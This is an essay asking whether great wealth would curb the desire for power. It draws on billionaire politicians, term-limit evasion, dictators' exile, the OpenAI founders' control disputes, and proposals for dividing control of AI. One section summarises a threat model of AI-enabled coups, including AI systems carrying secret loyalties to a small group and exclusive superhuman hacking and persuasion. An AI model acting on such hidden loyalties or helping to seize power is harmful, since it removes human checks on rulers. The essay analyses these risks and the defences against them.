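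Such sums are enormous, but we can infer little from them about how strongly the donors want power. Someone with $250 billion who gives $132 million is giving about the same share of their wealth as someone with $100,000 who gives $50. Many people give that much to a cause they only mildly support.

Many billionaires run companies, so they already have power over thousands of employees. Some may have no interest in politics because that power is enough for them. Others may want more power but dislike campaigning.

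The evidence on whether billionaires who get office go on to want more power is weak. The 242 billionaires held or sought 618 posts between them, and over 60% held or sought more than one. The French industrialist Serge Dassault accounted for 16. But each electoral term counts as a separate post, so a member of parliament who wins three elections in a row is counted three times without gaining any power. Only 13 of the 242 went from seeking a seat in a legislature to seeking an executive post, and six went the other way. We might expect more of them to seek higher office if power always made people want more of it, but Chinese delegates can't easily do so, and some of the others started near the top.

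Billionaires are also unusual people. In the lottery study, most participants said that $10 million or less would be enough for an ideal life. Someone who founded a company and kept working until he had a hundred times that amount is unlike them, and he may have wanted control all along. Making everyone as rich as a billionaire would not give everyone a billionaire's ambitions. Heirs would be better evidence of how wealth affects people's desire for power, since they didn't need any particular ambition to become rich, and lottery winners would be better still. Krcmaric and colleagues suggest comparing heirs with self-made billionaires but have not done so.

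### A prize for leaving office

If rulers want power mainly for the money, then paying them to leave should work. In 2006, the Sudanese-British telecoms billionaire Mo Ibrahim set up a prize for African leaders who govern well and leave office on time. Winners receive $5 million over ten years and then $200,000 a year for life, according to The EastAfrican's *No winner of 2019 Ibrahim Prize for Achievement in African Leadership*. They can also apply for another $200,000 a year for their own philanthropy. Campbell, in *Yet Again No Mo Ibrahim Prize Awarded*, thinks the prize is partly meant to free former presidents from money worries.

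A candidate must be a former head of state or government who came to power democratically, left in the last three years and served no longer than the constitution allowed. He must also have shown exceptional leadership, and the committee is strict about this. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2024) lists six winners:

| Year | Winner |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Joaquim Chissano, Mozambique |
| 2008 | Festus Mogae, Botswana |
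| 2011 | Pedro Pires, Cape Verde |
| 2014 | Hifikepunye Pohamba, Namibia |
| 2017 | Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, Liberia |
| 2020 | Mahamadou Issoufou, Niger |

Nelson Mandela received an honorary award in 2007. The committee found no winner for twelve of the years up to 2024.

There seems to be no published study of whether the prize has persuaded any leader to leave office. The list of winners can't show this, because they might have left anyway, as Chissano did in 2005, before the prize existed. The twelve years without a winner don't show that the prize failed, because a president may have left on time without impressing the committee.

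The bargaining model suggests that such a prize would most tempt presidents who haven't enriched themselves, and they may be the ones who least need persuading. Suppose a president would have $250,000 a year to live on whether he stayed or left, and the prize would triple that for ten years. If he were sure of winning and thought only about those years, he would give up control as long as k, the strength of his taste for control, was below 1.1. With a one-in-three chance of winning, k would have to be below 0.37. For a ruler who lives on $50 million a year, even a certain prize would add only 1%, which would outweigh a k of no more than 0.01. Dictators who never won a fair election aren't eligible.

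The prize also brings honour, but leaders can get that without leaving office. Africanews' *Chad's Déby wins 2026 African Peace Prize* (2026) reports that a different committee honoured President Mahamat Déby for managing Chad's political transition and taking in Sudanese refugees. By then, Chad had scrapped presidential term limits.

### Presidents who reach their term limit

Déby's case is fairly common. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay in office. Excluding the world's strongest democracies, the share was about half.

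None of the presidents who tried to evade term limits simply ignored the constitution. Two-thirds of the attempts involved amending it. Other presidents wrote a new constitution and claimed that it restarted the count, asked friendly judges to reinterpret the limit, or postponed elections. Some chose a successor they expected to control, as Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev, but two-thirds of the presidents who tried this failed. A president who cared mainly about status would have little reason to choose this strategy, because it gives up the title to keep the power. But a docile successor can also protect him from prosecution, so the strategy doesn't prove that he enjoys being in control.

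The other half of the presidents outside the strongest democracies left office at the end of their terms without trying to stay. Some of them may have wanted to stay but expected to fail, so their departures don't necessarily contradict Russell's view that people who hold power want more and more of it. About a third of the attempts to stay failed, mostly because the public resisted. In Burkina Faso, for example, protesters burned the parliament building. Colombia's constitutional court was the only court that stopped a president from staying. We therefore can't tell what a president wanted from whether he left or tried to stay.

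In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau (2020) argue that presidents with authoritarian ambitions are more likely to obey a term limit that makes them take a break than one that bans them for life. Taking a break is a version of taking turns, one of the compromises in the bargaining model. A president who expects to be back in five years gives up much less power than one who can never return. He may also be safer, because prosecutors have to consider that he could be in charge of them again.

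### Fear of life after office

A ruler may stay in office because he loves power or because he expects prison or death if he leaves. The second motive is close to Hobbes's argument about insecurity. If fear is part of why rulers stay, they should leave more readily when they have somewhere safe to go. The safety of exile would make no difference to a ruler who stayed only for love of power.

In 1979, Idi Amin of Uganda fled as his enemies closed in. He eventually settled in Saudi Arabia, where he lived in comfort until he died. In 2011, several countries offered Muammar Gaddafi of Libya a refuge if he would give up power, but he fought until rebels killed him. Gaddafi may have been more attached to power than Amin, but he also had reason to doubt that a refuge would last, because the International Criminal Court, which opened in 2002, had issued a warrant for his arrest.

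Offers of refuge have become harder to trust. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003 and was on trial for war crimes a few years later. *How international justice makes it harder dictators step down* (2017) describes research that found exile had become markedly less common, and suggests that new international courts are an important reason. Political Violence at Glance's *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (2017) also attributes the decline to the end of the Cold War, which left the superpowers with less reason to take in fallen allies.

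Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, argues that these courts give leaders who have already ordered atrocities more reason to keep fighting, because they can't retire safely abroad. He argues that the courts also give other leaders more reason not to order atrocities, because doing so would take away the option of safe exile. In an endorsement of his later book, *The Justice Dilemma*, the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders says he supports the argument with strong statistical evidence as well as case studies.

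If Krcmaric is right, some rulers stay in office out of fear and would otherwise leave. They may still love power. A ruler might like his job enough to refuse a refuge that might not be safe, but still accept a safe one.

Yahya Jammeh of Gambia accepted a safe exile after losing an election in December 2016 and at first refusing to leave. In January 2017 he flew to Equatorial Guinea, a dictatorship that doesn't belong to the International Criminal Court. Good Authority's *Where do ousted dictators go?* reports that the international community gave him "an extraordinary set of assurances" of a safe and dignified exile. The Globalist's *Golden Handcuffs* recommends more such deals, modeled on the one that removed Raoul Cédras from Haiti in 1994. Rulers like Wintrobe's tinpot, who want palaces and bank accounts, should find these deals attractive.

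But Jammeh and Cédras both agreed to leave only when foreign troops were about to remove them. Like Eubulus, who offered to sell his town to the man about to besiege it, they were choosing between a comfortable exit and probable defeat. We don't know what either would have demanded in return for leaving if nobody could have forced him out.

### Rulers who were rich and safe

A few rulers could have kept their wealth and safety whether they stayed or left, and they made different choices.

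King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan gave up power that hardly anyone was trying to take from him. In 1998 he handed the running of the government to a council of ministers and let the National Assembly remove a king by a two-thirds vote. He then had a democratic constitution drafted, and abdicated in favour of his son in 2006, aged 51. Many of his subjects said they would rather he kept ruling. His family kept the throne, with its comforts and prestige, but lost most of its control over policy. He may have wanted to avoid the serious trouble facing the monarchy in neighbouring Nepal, but a man with an unlimited appetite for power would probably have stayed until he was forced out.

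Juan Carlos of Spain is a less clear case. He inherited most of Franco's powers in 1975 and accepted a constitution three years later that left him almost none. The Greeks had recently voted to abolish the monarchy of his brother-in-law, Constantine, so Juan Carlos may have thought he could not keep both his powers and his throne for long. If so, his choice shows only that he preferred a secure, comfortable position to a risky and powerful one. Many people would choose the same, which gives the abundance argument some support.

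Hans-Adam II of Liechtenstein, whose family owns a bank and is extremely rich, made the opposite choice. In 2003 he asked voters for a constitution that would confirm and extend his powers, including the power to dismiss the government, and said he would move to Austria if they refused. About 64% agreed. He could have left safely and didn't need a salary, so neither insecurity nor money explains why he wanted the powers. He would rather have left than stayed as a figurehead, much like the party in the bargaining model who values half the control at much less than half of the whole. But he also offered voters the right to abolish the monarchy, which someone who wanted power above all else would not have done. A year later he passed his daily duties to his son.

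Michael Bloomberg had several billion dollars and faced no threat of prosecution when his second term as mayor of New York was ending. The city's voters had twice approved a two-term limit. In 2008, he persuaded the city council to raise it to three, then spent about $100 million of his own money to win a third term. His salary was $1 a year. Bloomberg said the city needed his financial experience in a banking crisis, and he may well have believed it. Like McClelland's public-spirited managers, he could have wanted to keep power because he thought he used it well. Whether or not he did, offering him money to give up the office would have been pointless. He left when his third term ended, and in 2020 he spent around a billion dollars trying to become president.

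Leaving office doesn't always mean giving up power, either. The billionaire Bidzina Ivanishvili founded a party in Georgia, became prime minister in 2012 and resigned after about a year. Krcmaric and colleagues' method would count this as a short political career, but many Georgians believe he has run the country from behind the scenes ever since.

These few cases show that some people who have everything money can buy still seek power, and that others give it up. They can't show how common either kind is, because records of politicians include people who wanted office, such as Bloomberg and Ivanishvili, but leave out the millions who never did.

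Kings are more useful evidence here because they don't have to compete for the job. Jigme Singye Wangchuck inherited the throne at 16, so in that respect he is closer than any president to a person picked at random and given a country. But his family had also brought him up to rule, and he had held power for decades before he gave it away. The engineering firm's staff have had neither experience. They may not know whether they would hand a country back, and we can't infer it from what kings or billionaires have done.

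## Disputes over who controls advanced AI

Several billionaires run companies that are building advanced AI. Two of them, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, have fought each other in court, which has revealed emails and notes that they and their colleagues wrote while arguing about who should be in charge.

In June 2015, Altman proposed to Musk that they build the first general AI and let a foundation own it. The foundation would use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious what that meant, a committee of five would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of court exhibits and company posts.

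### The founders' talks in 2017

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI was a non-profit with 55 staff and needed far more computing power than it could afford. OpenAI (2024) says in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that Musk, Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, agreed to create a company that could take investors' money. They then had to divide its shares and decide who would control it.

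The shares were the easier part of the negotiation. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of them. By OpenAI's account, he said on a call that he didn't care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Brockman's instinct was to split the shares equally. But Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and the others, thought Brockman and Sutskever would settle for stakes only slightly larger than a tenth of Musk's.

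They were much firmer about control. Zilis wrote in her notes of 28 August that their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). She thought they would let Musk have nearly full control for two or three years if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company and others could overrule him in extreme cases. Musk called this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

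Two weeks later he offered them a board of directors on which he would appoint four members and the other three founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen members. On a board of sixteen, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

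Musk's terms also required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new one. On a board of seven, any two directors could block a newcomer, so his four appointees could have kept their majority indefinitely. He may well have meant to let the board grow, but his proposed rules didn't require it. This is the problem Fearon described, in which one side can't commit to giving up an advantage later.

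On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they would give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire to work with Musk, but that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They feared he would keep that control, whatever he intended at the time. Musk ended the talks nine minutes later.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they hadn't pressed the question of control earlier because their shares seemed good enough, "so why worry?" The prospect of plenty of money had made them stop competing for control, which is the effect Drexler hopes abundance will have. But they changed their minds once they thought seriously about what control would mean if the project succeeded.

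They were suspicious of Altman too. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and complained that his stated reasons kept changing. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the talks as a power struggle that led to Altman getting the job, which Musk had also wanted.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI says that after creating a for-profit arm in 2019, it repeatedly offered him shares, in effect money without control, which he declined. His refusal suggests that money was not his main concern, though a man with his fortune could easily turn down a small stake for other reasons, such as disapproval of what OpenAI had become.

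### Altman's removal and return

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He had told the US Senate six months earlier that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and the directors sought no money from him. After an outside law firm reviewed the dismissal, OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about the company's finances or the safety of its products. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, later said that he had withheld information the board needed to oversee him, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

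OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without the staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the directors who had voted against him stayed on. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 and still runs the company.

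### A cap on returns, and its removal

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. If a $10 million investment grew to $10 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get the other $9 billion.

The cap set by contract how much profit was enough for an investor. Investors accepted it, which suggests that they didn't care much about returns above the cap or didn't expect to reach it. In March 2018, when Altman was considering a cap of 50 times the investment, Zilis wrote to Musk that four or five large companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons". They apparently cared more about access to the technology than about an unlimited return.

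OpenAI later wanted to issue ordinary shares with no cap on returns. In December 2024, it proposed a structure in which the non-profit would own shares but no longer control the business. Former employees and other critics objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control.

The restructuring took effect in October 2025 and made OpenAI's main business a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, with a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. It also appoints and can remove the company's directors. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) puts the value of the stake at about $130 billion.

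The Foundation therefore gave up its claim to nearly all the returns from an enormous success in exchange for about a quarter of the returns from any success, and it kept the deciding vote. This trade costs the Foundation the most money if AI creates almost unlimited wealth, which is the case the cap was meant for. But the deciding vote may matter less than it seems to, because the two boards had almost the same members when the new structure began.

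In February 2025, while the restructuring was under way, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's controlling interest, and the board unanimously refused. His lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI stopped the conversion and preserved the charity's mission. The directors may have refused for reasons other than a love of power, since they had a legal duty to the charity and could also argue that the price was too low.

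### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity to which he had given $38 million. Ruwitch (2026) reports that he wanted Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, the for-profit company to be dismantled, and up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's non-profit. He didn't ask for money for himself, and the first two demands concern who runs OpenAI and how it is structured.

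OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 a jury of nine found that Musk had waited too long to sue OpenAI. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day. As Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains, the case ended before jurors could consider whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about 2017.

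Musk said he would appeal. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), Musk and Altman were still trading insults online that summer, and Musk's AI company, xAI, was appealing in a separate case that accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. After the verdict, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, remained on course for one of the largest stock market listings ever.

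Both sides quoted selectively from the documents. Musk's lawyers quoted notes of a 2017 call in which he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic. OpenAI then published the surrounding lines, in which he discusses turning it into a company with a public purpose. In its own timeline, OpenAI says that Musk demanded "absolute control", but he wrote in the full email, which appears further down the page, that he expected his control to shrink quickly. We know about some of the phone calls only from the people who were arguing with him.

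Brockman's private journal is more revealing, since he wasn't writing for a judge. In November 2017 he wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk and turn it into a company without him. He seems to have wanted control and felt uneasy about how he might get it, although here too the lawyers chose which pages to quote.

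### Why they wanted control

Commercial advantage explains the lawsuit better than it explains the 2017 talks. By 2024, Musk owned a competitor, and a victory would have badly damaged OpenAI, its most famous rival. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow the company down, which Musk denied. But in 2017, he could apparently have had most of the shares if he had accepted firm limits on his control. Control of a company is also worth money, but that doesn't explain why the other founders offered to give up their own shares but not the limits.

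The emails express fear from the start. Altman wrote in May 2015 that if someone was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In February 2016, Musk wrote that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and would be very bad news if it won. Eighteen months later, Sutskever and Brockman told him that he feared an AI dictatorship under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, but that his own terms would let him become a dictator if he chose to. Hobbes's remedy for fear, a sovereign with absolute power, has the same weakness, because the person trusted to provide protection could become a dictator.

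Fear explains why all four men wanted OpenAI to beat Google, but not why any one of them had to be in charge of it, unless he also trusted his own judgement more than the others'. Musk apparently did. OpenAI says he told them he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it in the past. But he was willing to be overruled in some circumstances. In his email about the board, he wrote that if everyone else they had asked to join was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

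The best evidence for love of power comes from Sutskever and Brockman's September email, which says Musk had told them that he hated being a chief executive but needed to be one so that everyone would know he was in charge. If they reported him correctly, he was willing to do a job he disliked in return for visible control, a bit like a player in the Power Game paying to make the decision. But wanting to be known as the boss sounds more like a wish for status than for power. It could also have had a practical purpose, since investors and staff like to know who makes the decisions.

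Altman testified that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death, Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children. Someone who wants control only to steer a dangerous project safely has little reason to leave it to his heirs. But Altman was Musk's opponent, and Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* quotes him as testifying that Musk also said he hadn't thought about it much.

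Fear and self-confidence together seem enough to explain most of what these people did. Love of power may also have played a part, but none of them ever faced the choice that would reveal it, which is whether to give control to a rival they trusted who would have made the same decisions. More money would have satisfied only the commercial motive, and in 2017 that was the one they found easiest to compromise over.

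### Governments that promise to share and intend to lead

Governments promise to share the benefits of AI more readily than they offer to share the lead. China's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. In July 2025, its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise it. In *Winning the Race*, published the same month, the White House described a race for "global dominance" in AI and promised to export American technology to allies. Neither government has publicly offered to accept second place in return for a share of the proceeds.

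Companies talk the same way. In its post about Musk, OpenAI says it is critical for the United States to remain the global leader in AI, and in the next sentence says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The two aims are compatible if the leader is generous, but everyone else has to rely on that generosity.

In September 2026, the United States and China reached an understanding on tariffs at a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that they would also open a channel for AI incidents and begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Within days, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

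Tariffs are largely about money, and the two governments could bargain over them. The incident channel may stop them from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would remove one reason for fear. Neither agreement settles who will lead. We can't tell from public statements whether the leaders want to lead for its own sake, since a frightened government and an ambitious one would both say they had to stay ahead.

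Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which has cost American companies money. In December 2025, Trump seemed willing to trade part of the country's lead in AI for money when he said that Nvidia could sell one fairly advanced chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. The permission did not extend to Nvidia's most advanced chips.

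### What very great wealth could settle

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), expect that after AGI the people who make society's decisions could be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Most people's desire for their own comfort weakens quickly as they get richer, while other desires weaken slowly or not at all, so a person with enough wealth will devote nearly all of it to whichever desire is hardest to satisfy.

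Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's utility is the logarithm of what she consumes plus 0.01 for every unit she spends on some other goal. She spends her first 100 units of wealth on herself and everything beyond that on the goal. If she has 1,000 units, she spends 90% of her wealth on the goal, and if she has a million, she spends 99.99%.

Her goal might be charitable, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that she might instead want to own more galaxies than a rival, or to fill them with shrines to herself. They also note that today's billionaires give away about 6% of the income their wealth could produce, so great wealth doesn't reliably make people generous. Abundance could turn a faint wish for power over others into her main project. She might still struggle to get that power, because anyone whose obedience she wanted to buy would also be rich.

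Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade between people who value different things. Most people might want a pleasant version of ordinary life, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies within reach, both get almost everything they want. Even groups that want to use the same resources can sometimes combine their aims. A group that values only bliss and one that values mainly wisdom could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

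Trades between parties with different values fail when both want the same thing for incompatible purposes. In one example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, so each has less to gain from a deal with the other than with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Similarly, two parties that each want the final say over a technology have much less to offer each other than a party that wants the final say and one that wants clean rivers.

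The timing of a deal also matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some people might get most of what they want from a bargain struck now, because they still lack goods that would quickly satisfy them. Once they are very rich, they will want only more of the things that never satisfy them. If they are right, it would be a mistake to postpone the question of control until everyone is rich, on the assumption that wealth will make people calmer.

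They also expect superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible. Such contracts would remove the main obstacle to the compromises in the bargaining model, but the parties would have to make them while each still had something to bargain with. Moorhouse and MacAskill list concentrated power among the things that could prevent trade, mainly because a small group may not include anyone with the right values. A small group that controlled everything would also not need anyone else's consent.

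### Taking power without many helpers

OpenAI's staff could overturn their board's decision in 2023 because the board needed them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this kind of check on power in whole countries. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse his orders. If AI systems could do their work, he would no longer need their cooperation.

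Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a short version of the report, gives three ways in which this could happen:

1. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
2. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that appear to serve everyone, including systems that the government or the army later uses.
3. A few people could keep for themselves AI that is better than any human expert at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

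"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the people most likely to attempt a coup using AI, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

The argument concerns what people could do, not what they want, but what they could do affects how much they would have to want power to fight for it. In the version of the bargaining model where both sides keep an equal material share, a party with k = 1 never fights if fighting would halve what everyone consumes. If AI allowed a takeover that destroyed only 5%, the same party would attempt one whenever its chance of success was above 55%. A bloodless coup that destroyed little could therefore tempt people whose desire for power is quite ordinary.

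The argument depends on the plotters having AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and on their opponents lacking it. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the argument to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that is unusually good at hacking. The writer expects competitors to catch up quickly, after which ever smaller groups could disrupt important computer systems at a critical moment. But disrupting a government is much easier than replacing one, and if many groups have similar models, defenders will have them too, which makes the third route harder.

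### Proposals for dividing control

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to share their most advanced systems with several parties, check the systems for secret loyalties and enforce rules against misuse. They want governments to supervise the companies more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures would make a coup harder but would not reduce anyone's desire for power. Other proposals would divide control of the companies, or divide control of the technology between countries.

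If millions of people owned shares in the leading AI companies, fewer of them would need to fight over the profits. Wide ownership deals well with the commercial motive, but it spreads control only if shareholders' votes can affect the companies' decisions. When Brockman and Zilis discussed Musk's terms in 2017, one of them asked what power a given percentage of the shares would bring if the board made all the decisions and its seats were fixed. OpenAI's stock market listing raises a similar question, because the Foundation will still choose the directors unless the rules change.

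If people can sell their votes, a few people may end up with most of them. Someone content with her dividend might sell her vote cheaply, and the most likely buyers are people who want power. A rule against selling votes would prevent this and ease the fear of a hostile boss, since the owners could dismiss him. But millions of small owners rarely act together, and whoever ran the company would still make the day-to-day decisions, so the job would continue to attract people who enjoy command.

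*The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) describes trustees with no financial stake in the company who gradually gain the right to choose a majority of its directors. The OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors has a similar purpose. Such arrangements address the commercial motive by giving the final say to people who don't profit from their decisions.

Disinterested trustees may have as much excessive faith in their own judgement as anyone, and they may also enjoy power. Control by trustees also depends on the rules that protect it. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and OpenAI's board found in 2023 that it couldn't enforce a decision that the staff rejected. A foreign government that fears the company won't fear it much less because a trust chooses the directors.

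**Outside evaluators.** In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI laboratories. Anthropic committed to this, and ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. If the evaluators can see enough, they could reassure rivals and the public that nobody is hiding a dangerous system or building one with a secret loyalty. This would address fear more directly than shares or trusts do.

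But evaluators who only observe leave every decision with the person in charge. An executive who loves power keeps it, and one who is sure of his own judgement can read a critical report and carry on. The evaluators would limit him only if they could stop a release, or if their findings led a court or government to stop it. A company can also withdraw from a voluntary pledge when it becomes expensive, which is when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest.

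**Agreements between states.** Two governments that race mainly because they fear each other could agree on limits and let inspectors check compliance. They could go further and build the most powerful systems in a joint laboratory, where nothing could run without both governments' consent. Because their main motive is fear, this veto would give each government nearly all it needs.

A veto wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted to lead, or one that sincerely believed its own values should shape the technology, because the other side could block everything it hoped to do. Unless both sides could detect secret work elsewhere, each would have a reason to keep a second laboratory. The US–China dialogue has produced nothing close to such an agreement, but each government could use it to find out whether the other would accept a veto or insist on being in charge.
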